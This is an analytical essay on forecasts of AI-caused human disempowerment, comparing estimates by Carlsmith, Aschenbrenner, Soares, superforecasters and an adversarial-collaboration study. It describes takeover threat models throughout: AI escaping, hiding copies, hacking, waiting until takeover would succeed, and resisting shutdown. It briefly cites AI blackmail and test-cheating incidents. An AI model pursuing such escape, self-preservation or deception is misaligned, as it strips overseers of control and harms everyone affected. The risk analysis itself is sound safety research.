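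### How far this is from a trillion dollars

None of these incidents comes close to meeting premise 4. The blackmail happened in a fictional company, the cheating in METR's tests, and the research model was inside OpenAI. No damage to the public has been reported from any of them. The direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes was about 2% of the premise's trillion-dollar threshold, and even Chernobyl fell short of it.

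The threshold is easier to reach than these comparisons suggest because the damage can be spread over many systems and several decades. A thousand separate failures costing a billion dollars each would be enough. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, which is well above the threshold.

The lack of serious damage so far is weak evidence about who is right, because both sceptics and pessimists would have expected it. Suppose a sceptic would have given a 99% chance that no trillion-dollar failure would occur by the end of 2026, and a pessimist 95%. The absence of one then favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. A much smaller failure could be far more informative. If a deployed system sought power and cost its users a few million dollars, the important evidence would be whether they and their competitors kept using similar systems.

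## From large-scale failure to human disempowerment

Premise 5 is that, if misaligned systems have sought power and cost the world more than a trillion dollars, their power-seeking will keep growing until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Soares and Kokotajlo put the chance at 95%, Carlsmith at 40%, and Thorstad at 0.5%, so the highest estimate is 190 times the lowest. The superforecasters' final median was 5%, which is the main reason their overall estimate is so far below Carlsmith's. Respondents to Bates's survey also differed more on this premise than on any other.

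The premise requires that AI systems seek much more power than they already have, defeat everyone who tries to stop them, and keep the power they gain. Thorstad doubts the first condition. Very few people seek total control over everyone else, partly because most don't find it appealing. Similarly, an AI that steals computing power to finish a task might seek nothing more once the task is done. Carlsmith also allows for limited power-seeking, since developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly even if it still seeks power in other ways.

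*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Under this definition, premise 5 would be false even if AI ruled for ten years before humans successfully revolted.

### Why people might regain control

Aschenbrenner, who gave the premise 20%, made the most detailed case for a low probability in his answers to Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that powerful agents with objectionable aims already exist and keep one another in check. China has 1.4 billion people and the second largest military, and Amazon has aims quite unlike society's, yet neither has taken over. He expected a misaligned AI to face the same resistance, because people could use many other capable AI systems against it, including ones specialised for defending computer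 networks.

Carlsmith replied that rivalry among AI systems wouldn't necessarily help humans. He imagined several equally powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check for ever while people had no say in anything. The outcome for humans depends on whether they can still compete, using the tools they control.

He saw two ways they might. They could learn to align systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would solve the problem, or they could rely on other advantages, such as specialised AI, computer security and existing armies. He thought the second would be a temporary fix at best, because the misaligned systems would keep improving, and he suspected that this was his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

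They also disagreed about whether people could set one AI against another. Aschenbrenner thought this would be fairly easy, and that a takeover would require the AI systems of rival militaries to fail in the same way and then cooperate. Carlsmith answered that a misaligned system sent to fight another might take power for itself, and that anyone who wanted it to win would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. The systems could also fail in similar ways without conspiring, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

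Aschenbrenner's argument about hardware is more concrete. AI runs on physical chips, so a navy can intercept shipments of them and missiles can destroy data centres. He thought a takeover would require a large fraction of the world's computing power, and saw no reason why people would allow that. Carlsmith agreed that concentrated hardware would make the biggest systems easier to track. But training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so an escaped system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's total. It could also buy or steal more, or persuade people to host it. The hardware argument is therefore strong while a system is confined to a few known buildings, but much weaker once it has spread.

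Other physical limits would slow a takeover. Carlsmith's report lists eleven things that could help a power-seeking system, including money, secrecy, human workers and automated factories, and people could try to deny it each one. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and much scientific work needs laboratories that are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to a large organisation with good technology. But AI systems could restore themselves from copies, would be immune to human diseases, and might have no known location to retaliate against.

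Aschenbrenner also expected people to respond forcefully. He thought societies were already far too cautious about new technology. The United States had halted use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects in the middle of a pandemic. In 2020 no country had tested vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, although he thought a country that did so could have had vaccines at least six months earlier and gained a huge advantage. Carlsmith found this caution somewhat reassuring. But halting one vaccine caused little disruption because Americans had two others. Shutting down AI systems that hospitals, banks and armies depended on would be far more disruptive, even after a disaster.

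Even a complete defeat might not last, and Thorstad's review was sceptical of permanent disempowerment in particular. If humans who had lost power had a 1% chance of regaining it each year, the chance that they would still be powerless would be 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years. A permanent loss therefore requires the yearly chance of recovery to fall almost to zero.

No human ruler has held power permanently, partly because rulers die and depend on soldiers who can change sides. An AI with backup copies and automated weapons would have neither weakness, and it could make humanity's loss of power permanent at once by killing everyone. Doubts about permanence are a good reason for an estimate below 95%, but an estimate as low as 0.5% on those grounds alone would require being nearly certain that AI rule would be as fragile as human rule.

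### Why stopping one failure may not be enough

Carlsmith argued that an adequate response would have to address at least one of the causes of the disaster. Under Premise 5, safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and people have strong incentives to build APS systems. Many developers may also be able to build them. Shutting down the systems responsible would not change any of these conditions.

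Competition would also continue. If safe methods make AI slower or more expensive, they put the developers who adopt them at a disadvantage, along with anyone using aligned AI to defend against misaligned AI. Some dangerous systems might have behaved well for years because they expected to be caught if they misbehaved. A disaster caused by other systems could weaken the authorities enough that these systems would no longer expect to be caught.

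Containing one failure also wouldn't create the lasting safety that Lifland asked forecasters to consider in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows how reliably people would have to contain each trillion-dollar failure to match three estimates of premise 5. This new calculation assumes that every failure has the same independent chance of leading to disempowerment.

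| Trillion-dollar failures by 2070 | Containment rate implied by 5% | Implied by 40% | Implied by 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 55% |

If there are five failures, a forecaster who gives people a 90% chance of containing each one would still arrive at Carlsmith's 40%. Arriving at the superforecasters' 5% would require a 99% chance of containing each. But if the first disaster leads to reforms that prevent the others, only the first row matters. Much of the disagreement about premise 5 is therefore about whether people would fix the cause after the first disaster or only clean up the damage.

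Humans might also reach a truce with an AI and share power with it. Carlsmith imagined this happening if the AI had so many hidden copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet, or if its weapons made fighting it too destructive. Premise 5 would be false for as long as the truce lasted, but he thought the situation would already be dire. He also doubted that the truce would be stable, since a system with long-term goals would have reason to keep gaining power.

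Carlsmith's 40% estimate reflects both sides of this argument and doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. When a reader complained that a draft hadn't shown how the failures would grow to affect everyone and become permanent, he agreed that it could include more on this.

### Whether a system could do such damage without being able to win

Soares also defended his 95% by arguing, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. If he is right, humanity will rarely face an AI disaster that it could recover from.

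Soares's argument depends on his view that the main limit on a takeover is the quality of a system's thinking. He reasoned that a system with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people to do physical work. With a deep enough understanding of proteins, it might design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He also thought such abilities would arrive abruptly, since a system that has worked out 90% of a design can't do 90% of the damage. Similarly, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

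Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing than the point about unfinished designs. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before any could cross the Atlantic. He also found takeover much harder to imagine without microscopic machines, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking ability, which Soares thought were realistic and easily sufficient. But Carlsmith accepted part of the argument, telling Aschenbrenner that there might be only a narrow range of systems frightening enough to cause a worldwide halt but too weak to take over. He considered raising his 40% for a similar reason.

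A narrow range matters only if AI improves in large enough steps to jump over it. Suppose that causing a trillion dollars of damage requires a capability score of 100 and taking over requires 110. If each new generation of AI gains 10 points, the first one to reach 100 will always fall short of 110. If each gains 40 points, the first one to reach 100 could land anywhere from 100 to 140, and on average it will be too weak to take over only one time in four. Nobody knows the size of the range or of the steps.

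The same issue came up in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a review of the book, quotes the reviewer as arguing that continuous progress means "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Continuous progress implies this only if the steps are small compared with the gap and people notice the early failures.

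A system that can estimate its chances of taking over also has a reason to wait until it is likely to succeed. If dangerous systems wait, there will be fewer contained disasters, and any disaster that does start will be more likely to end in takeover. This would lower the probability of premise 4 and raise that of premise 5.

Soares's argument is much weaker if the trillion dollars is the combined damage from thousands of fairly weak systems, none of them necessarily close to being able to take over the world. Soares remarked that a trillion dollars isn't a huge sum these days and offered to use ten trillion instead. A higher threshold would exclude more minor failures, so estimates for premise 4 should fall and estimates for premise 5 should rise.

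### How the imagined disaster affects the answer

Premise 4 requires the damage to come from misaligned power-seeking, so an ordinary accident doesn't satisfy it, however expensive it is. Very different events still could, and a forecaster who pictures a long series of thefts will give premise 5 a lower probability than one who pictures an organised attempt to seize power.

Two forecasters can agree that a series of minor failures would lead to disempowerment 3% of the time and an organised attempt would do so 60% of the time, yet still give very different answers to premise 5.

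| Share of trillion-dollar disasters that are organised attempts | Resulting probability for premise 5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 31.5% |
| 90% | 54.3% |

The highest answer is about six times the lowest, even though the forecasters agree about how well humanity would cope with each type of disaster. Two published estimates could therefore differ by a factor of six without any disagreement about human resilience.

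Combining premises 4 and 5 removes some of this ambiguity, because the combined estimate doesn't depend on how someone divides the path from deployment to disempowerment between the two premises. The last column below shows the product of the two published numbers.

| Estimator | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
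| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, final medians | 25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Anonymous 1 looks pessimistic about disempowerment alone but is more optimistic than Aschenbrenner about the two premises together. This makes sense if Anonymous 1 expected people to stop nearly every failure early, so that only the worst would cause a trillion dollars in damage.

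The table also shows that combining premises 4 and 5 raises the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest from 190 to about 600. If people disagreed mainly about where premise 4 ends and premise 5 begins, combining the two would bring their answers closer together, so differences in how people picture the disaster can't explain most of the spread. Most people who expect large failures also expect humanity to handle them badly.

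Aschenbrenner's 20% is low partly because he mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment. He said he would have given premise 6 a lower probability if he had also counted takeovers by subtly misaligned systems. His estimate therefore isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 40%, which covers any permanent and unintended loss of power.

Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* divides the argument differently, without the trillion-dollar threshold. Its first premise is that it is possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Someone who doubts that AI could ever defeat the world's governments would reject that premise, but might accept Carlsmith's first four premises and object only to the fifth.

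### Hacking and computer defence

Several of these arguments depend on how well AI can break into computers, because hacking would help a system get money, computing power and control of machinery. Aschenbrenner expected very advanced defensive AI to obstruct such hacking. Carlsmith agreed that these defences would help greatly if they worked, but thought it plausible that APS systems would have the advantage here too. APS systems could also gain power without hacking, by deceiving people, threatening them or trading with them.

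Carlsmith adds that hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of the time. A test in which AI broke into an undefended network would therefore be weak evidence about premise 5, because it would leave out the defensive systems Aschenbrenner was counting on.

Successful hacking also wouldn't by itself make humans' loss of power permanent. A company can disconnect a compromised network and restore it from backups. To keep power permanently, an AI would have to prevent such recovery everywhere, including on machines that people had taken offline.

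### Losing control without a disaster

People could also lose power gradually, without the trillion-dollar failure that premise 4 requires. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process in which people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. People might survive and even live comfortably throughout this process.

Humans could be disempowered this way even if no AI system set out to seize power. A company might let AI make more of its decisions because its competitors do, and a government might do the same because its officials can't keep up. Each choice to delegate could be sensible by itself, but over time fewer people would be able to do the work without AI, and fewer institutions would be able to overrule it.

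Delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, they may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the rules. Existing safeguards may also remain good enough even as the gap widens between what AI can do and what people can control. The analysis is conceptual and gives no probability. It explains what would make a loss of control permanent but doesn't show that this is happening. Better evidence would be a case where an organisation tried to take decisions back from AI and couldn't.

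The gradual route mostly belongs outside the six premises of Carlsmith's argument. It gives no direct reason to raise the probability of premise 5, which covers what happens after a trillion-dollar failure, but it can greatly increase a low overall estimate. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, and adding a 1% chance of catastrophe by the gradual route would raise the total to 1.2%, six times as high.

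Gradual dependence on AI could also raise the estimate for premise 5 indirectly. Carlsmith expected automated factories, power grids and weapons to be easier for a misaligned system to control than ones that need human workers. Most of the defences Aschenbrenner relied on assume that people can still run things themselves after shutting down the AI. If a trillion-dollar failure came after decades of automation, people might know which systems to switch off but be unable to manage without them.

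## Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe

The last premise is that it would be an existential catastrophe if misaligned AI permanently took power from nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith put this at 95%, which reduces his total by only a twentieth. The superforecasters' final median was 40%, which reduces their total from 0.5% to 0.2%. If they had agreed with Carlsmith on this premise alone, their total would still have been about a tenth of his, because they doubted that AI failures would lead to disempowerment.

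### A split that the median conceals

Few superforecasters seem to have thought the probability was close to 40%. The 21 who answered alone in September 2022 mostly gave very high or very low estimates.

| Answer on premise 6 | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 6 | 2 |
| 50% to 78% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% or more | 2 | 7 |

Nobody answered between 20% and 50%. The low answers came mainly from the forecasters Good Judgment listed as AI experts, whose median was 20%, compared with 95% for the others. The groups are small, so the gap could be partly luck, but it is much larger than the gap between them on alignment difficulty.

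When answers divide like this, the median can move a lot even if nobody changes their mind. The September median was 76.5%, based on 20 numerical answers. Adding six forecasters who answered 20% would have lowered it to 35%. The fall to 40% could therefore be due entirely to the forecasters who joined before the final round.

The estimates from Carlsmith's other reviewers were much closer to his own. Among those who gave this premise a number, only Anonymous 2 put it below 50%. Even Thorstad, who thought the whole chain of events extremely unlikely, gave this step 98%.

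### What a low answer could mean

A forecaster who gives this premise 10% may think that a future run by AI would probably be good, may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, or may have forgotten to assume that humanity had already lost power.

The answers give some evidence that some respondents forgot to assume disempowerment when they estimated the chance of catastrophe. Someone who made that mistake would be estimating the chance that humanity loses power *and* that this is a catastrophe, which can't be higher than their figure for disempowerment. AI Expert 1 gave 0.1% for both. Non-expert 8 gave less than 0.5% for disempowerment and "<.5% or 5%" for catastrophe, which may be answers to two readings of the question. The mistake could also explain the answers of AI Experts 7 and 9. It explains the other four low answers less well, because they all gave a higher number for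 catastrophe than for disempowerment. AI Expert 5, for example, gave 20% for catastrophe and 12% for disempowerment.

Anonymous 2 gave this premise a probability far below 0.1%, which Carlsmith suspected was due to a misreading. Taken literally, the answer means Anonymous 2 was almost certain that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would not be an existential catastrophe.

Reading "catastrophe" more narrowly would also lower the answer considerably. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks human extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Applying that ratio to Carlsmith's 95% gives 19%, and three of the eight low answers were exactly 20%. The match may be a coincidence, but someone who expects AI rule to be as bad as Carlsmith does could still give a low answer by counting only extinction as a catastrophe.

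The forecasters who gave low probabilities for catastrophe also tended to give low probabilities for disempowerment. Their median for disempowerment was about 3%, compared with 20% among those who gave catastrophe 95% or more. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they forgot that the catastrophe question was conditional, but also if they held a belief that Aschenbrenner set out in his review.

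### Whether the AI's values would be so bad

Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50%. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he argued that people would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and probably win, as they did against the Nazis, so the systems that did take over would mostly be ones people didn't mind very much. He imagined an AI that tries to maximise GDP and understands it well enough not to just falsify the statistics. It might neglect opera, but people would be fairly well off. He compared the typical outcome to the wrong political party winning an election.

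A simple calculation shows how this links the last two premises. Suppose half of the AI systems that could take power have slightly wrong goals and nobody resists them, while the other half would ruin the future. If people stop 90% of the ruinous systems, 9% of the remaining takeovers are ruinous. If people stop only 10% of them, the figure is 47%. A forecaster who expects people to stop most ruinous systems has a reason to assign both premises lower probabilities, and some of the superforecasters may have reasoned this way.

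Carlsmith rejected the starting point because he thought that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, people would lose power despite badly wanting to keep it. The premises also assume that misaligned power-seeking has already done a trillion dollars of damage, which would give people good reason to mind losing power. Aschenbrenner could reply that people have put up with climate change, which he gives as an example of damage on that scale.

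They also disagreed about how much harm a slightly wrong goal would do. Carlsmith thought that few sets of values would produce a good future if a very powerful system pursued them to the limit, an idea known as value fragility. GDP and human welfare go together today, but he expected that they would not if an AI maximised GDP. It could, for instance, have machines trade with one another while people went without. He was concerned about goals with no particular connection to what people care about, such as getting clicks on a website, rather than about an evil AI.

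This argument is convincing for a system that pursues one measure without limit, but weaker for a system with many moderate aims, including some concern for people. Carlsmith and Garfinkel's debate about alignment difficulty was partly about whether training would produce such a system.

Aschenbrenner's other reason was that an AI might have better values than humans. Evolution is a crude process that was selecting for something other than morality, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality. Training might do the same, and a smarter mind might be better at working out what is right. He saw no way to distinguish the AI's situation from ours, so he took this as grounds for halving the probability of catastrophe.

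Carlsmith questioned whether a system trained to maximise clicks would end up with something like human morality. If it wouldn't, he thought, anyone still unsure whether its values or their own were more worth pursuing must be sceptical about morality in general. He accepted that intelligent systems might learn to cooperate because it benefits them, but doubted that this would protect those with little power. He thinks that what is right for people to pursue depends closely on what they happen to care about. A reader who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover moral truths, and that discovering them would change how it acts, has a reason to put the probability below 95%.

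Aschenbrenner may also have counted some of the same doubt twice in his 50%, since his 20% for disempowerment (premise 5) already left out most of the harmless takeovers. Suppose harmless and harmful takeovers were equally likely, and he had left out all of the harmless ones. The chance of any takeover would then be 40%, and the chance of a harmful one would be 20%. Halving that 20% because some takeovers are harmless would be a mistake, though halving it because an AI might have better values than ours would not. Without any reduction at premise 6, his total would be about 1% instead of 0.5%.

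### When people ought to have handed over power

Christian Tarsney, who gave the premise 80%, raised the possibility that humans would refuse to give AI systems power those systems ought to have, and then lose it against their will. The loss would be unintended, as the premise requires, but the outcome could be better than the one people were trying to preserve.

Garfinkel, who gave this premise a 75% probability, described in his answers to Open Philanthropy how disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe. If AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, people might enslave them, make systems that suffer, or allow far fewer of them to exist than would be best. Carlsmith had argued that if AI should eventually have power, it is hard to see how an accident would produce a better result than a deliberate choice. Garfinkel replied that people may never be willing to make that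 choice, in which case AI could gain power only by accident.

This is a good reason to give less than 100%, but only modestly less, because an AI that seized power might not free other AIs. It might treat them as badly as people had, or worse.

Garfinkel also imagined something like a benign dictator, an AI that cares about welfare and inequality but won't let anybody switch it off. If human values are likely to get worse over time, people alive today might prefer that arrangement. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment as long as people can still direct large amounts of resources as they wish. That reply keeps his 95% high by not counting a fairly good outcome as disempowerment under premise 5, so anyone who adopts it should also exclude such outcomes from their estimate for that premise.

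Competition might also make losing human control matter less. If some kinds of AI reliably beat others, the same kinds of digital mind could fill the future whether or not researchers solve alignment, and people would have been unable to steer it very far even if they had kept control. Carlsmith found this point helpful.

### How much of the premise is a forecast

Carlsmith objected to deferring to superforecasters on this premise because the question is largely ethical, and no event will settle how valuable a future is. But low answers also imply a factual forecast. Anyone who counts extinction as a catastrophe must give the premise at least the probability that the AI kills everyone after a permanent takeover, so an answer of 20% implies at least an 80% chance that some people would survive. Superforecasters may be able to help estimate that chance, and Carlsmith's objection applies mainly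 to how bad the future would be for the survivors.

His standard for those survivors was demanding, because he also counted the cosmic resources they could otherwise have used. He mentioned that AI systems might run their own economy and expand into space much faster than humans. People on Earth could still be comfortable. Someone who cares mainly about how those people live might not consider this a catastrophe, but someone who thinks most of the possible value lies beyond Earth could consider it an enormous loss.

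Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe also depends on what a future under AI is compared with. Suppose that humanity, if it stays in control, has a 20% chance of a future worth 100 and an 80% chance of one worth 10, for an average of 28, and that a future under AI would be worth 20. Losing control then lowers the average by less than a third but the best available outcome by four-fifths. Carlsmith's definition refers to the value of the paths civilisation *could* take, which can support either comparison. Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about where humanity is heading by itself, and Carlsmith granted that enough such pessimism makes less seem to be at stake.

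### How the choice of endpoint changes the total

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three permanent endpoints: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of meaningful influence over the future. In the last case, people could still be healthy and numerous. Conversely, a disaster could kill billions and still leave the survivors able to rebuild.

To see how much this matters, suppose that if AI permanently takes power, there is a 20% chance that humans go extinct, a 10% chance that they survive in a permanently collapsed civilisation, a 60% chance that they survive in some other much worse future, and a 10% chance that things turn out well. The table applies these invented figures to the chance of disempowerment that each set of estimates implies.

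| What counts as a catastrophe | Premise 6 | Carlsmith's total | Superforecasters' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 20% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| Extinction or permanent collapse | 30% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Any drastic loss of value | 90% | 4.9% | 0.47% |
| Any permanent loss of power | 100% | 5.4% | 0.52% |

The definition alone can change a total by a factor of five. It can't explain the difference between Carlsmith's estimates and the superforecasters', which are a factor of ten apart in every row, but it could easily make people who expect the same future appear to disagree.

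Published studies use definitions from different rows of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration counted extinction, or a collapse that for a million years holds either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. A prosperous world under permanent AI rule would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki's classification is closest to the last row, which makes premise 6 true by definition and leaves only five steps in Carlsmith's argument. They acknowledge that calling disempowerment existential involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Their classification makes those judgements part of the definition, where readers are less likely to notice them.

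They also distinguish a catastrophe from an existential outcome. If a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, and humanity would avoid all three permanent endpoints in 80% of such cases, the existential risk from catastrophes is 2%. A further 1% chance of losing power gradually, without any such catastrophe, would bring the total existential risk to 3%. The same person could therefore truthfully report 10%, 2% or 3%, depending on whether the question is about catastrophe, existential risk from catastrophe, or all existential risk from AI.

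The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters about extinction and about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters' median probabilities of AI causing these by 2100 were 2.1% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Neither question covers a world where everyone survives but humans no longer decide anything important, so a forecaster could give low answers to both and still think disempowerment likely.

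## What other studies of the disagreement found

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why superforecasters and AI experts disagreed so much about AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 people who were much more concerned. The participants didn't work from Carlsmith's premises, so their answers are a useful check on whether the late premises matter as much as they appear to in his reviewers' estimates. The check isn't fully independent, because most of the sceptics were superforecasters and Open Philanthropy funded both this study and the Good Judgment one.

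### Eight weeks of discussion

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants debated on a forum and had regular video calls in which one person from each group summarised the other's position.

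*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that few participants changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to AI as the reason. Governments were starting to pay attention to AI at the time, just after GPT-4's release.

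By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause of the gap. But the Institute had picked participants who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap isn't typical of people who think about AI.

### Four sources of disagreement

Both groups thought powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably exist by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. As with Carlsmith and Good Judgment's superforecasters, the low estimates of catastrophe didn't come from doubting that such systems would arrive.

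Rosenberg and colleagues name four things the groups did disagree about. The table matches each to the nearest of Carlsmith's premises. This comparison is new and approximate.

| Source of disagreement | Nearest premises | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant area | Timelines, disempowerment | Some important tasks will need people for a long time | AI will speed up its own development |
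| How often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction | Alignment difficulty | Such goals are possible, but nobody has shown that they are likely | Many different goals would give AI a reason to take resources from people |
| Whether killing everyone will stay difficult | Disempowerment, catastrophe | People are resilient and live all over the planet | A much cleverer AI would find methods people can't foresee |
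| How well society will respond | High-impact failures, disempowerment | People will react to early harm | Rules usually come after an incident, and competition discourages caution |

None of the four rows is about incentives, a premise that also explained almost none of the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. Disempowerment appears in three of the rows.

Much of the disagreement in the first row is about what happens after powerful AI exists, rather than when it will be developed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, centuries after the date by which they were 90% sure powerful AI would exist. Sceptics explained that the last few per cent of tasks might take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that physical skills might lag behind cognitive ones.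 They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. In Carlsmith's argument, most of these doubts would lower the estimates for high-impact failures and disempowerment.

The third row matters less for Carlsmith's argument, where survivors can still be disempowered, than for this study, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%. They still differed by a factor of 32, compared with the initial factor of 250 for existential catastrophe.

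The groups' estimates were closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

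These are medians, so the columns don't have to add up. The sceptics expected much of the danger to come later, which supports the suggestion that Carlsmith's 2070 deadline lowered the superforecasters' estimates. The sceptics didn't necessarily expect eventual extinction, since the list includes much milder outcomes.

### How to score a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out the estimate for the case where it didn't happen, because the two cases have to average out to the person's current estimate. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the event:

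P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". Their estimate falls to 6.2% if the answer is yes and rises to 29.7% if it's no.

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A yes would remove three-quarters of this person's worry, but the far more likely no would add less than five percentage points. To be a good crux, a question needs both a large effect and a reasonable chance of having it. The study's measure, called the value of information, combines the two:

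value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures how far an estimate moves from p to q:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

In the example, D is 0.123 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.006 for the rise to 29.7%, so the question's value is about 0.029. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.562, so the question is about 5% as informative as the oracle. At least half of the concerned participants considered at least one question that was about this informative or more so. For the sceptics the corresponding figure was nearly 10%, but the oracle's value was much smaller for them because they were already almost certain of the outcome.

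Questions that one group found informative often wouldn't change the other group's estimates. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Two of the five, Soares and Nanda, also reviewed Carlsmith's report. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. Each group apparently trusted its own side to be convinced only by good evidence, and trusted the other side's judgement much less.

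### The question about autonomous AI

A different calculation measures how much the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. By this measure, the best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for two participants with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

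| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a positive finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

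That is one percentage point less than before. The researchers report a reduction of about 5%, slightly more than this arithmetic gives, because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. That is very little for the best question they tried, even though no single question was likely to close most of the gap.

The gap between Blake and Yael narrows only if evaluators find nothing. The concerned group's medians show the same tendency, with 22.8% after a negative answer and 25% after a positive one. Some concerned participants would be reassured by a positive finding, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding but thought one only 1% likely, so this tenfold increase hardly affects the expected gap.

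As of early December 2026, the question still appears to be open. The UK AI Security Institute published a related result on December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, they faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access. This skill would help a model acquire resources and spread, but the test didn't show that either model could copy itself or resist shutdown in the real world.

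The wording may also make a yes answer hard to interpret, because the evaluators decide what counts as effective. It might be enough for a model to avoid shutdown by renting servers from several companies and restarting its copies whenever someone deleted one, or it might have to break into well-defended data centres, which would be much harder. Still, with four years left and hacking ability improving this fast, the sceptics' 1% looks too low. If evaluators do find these abilities and the sceptics respond as they predicted, the two medians will still be far apart, at 1% and 25%.

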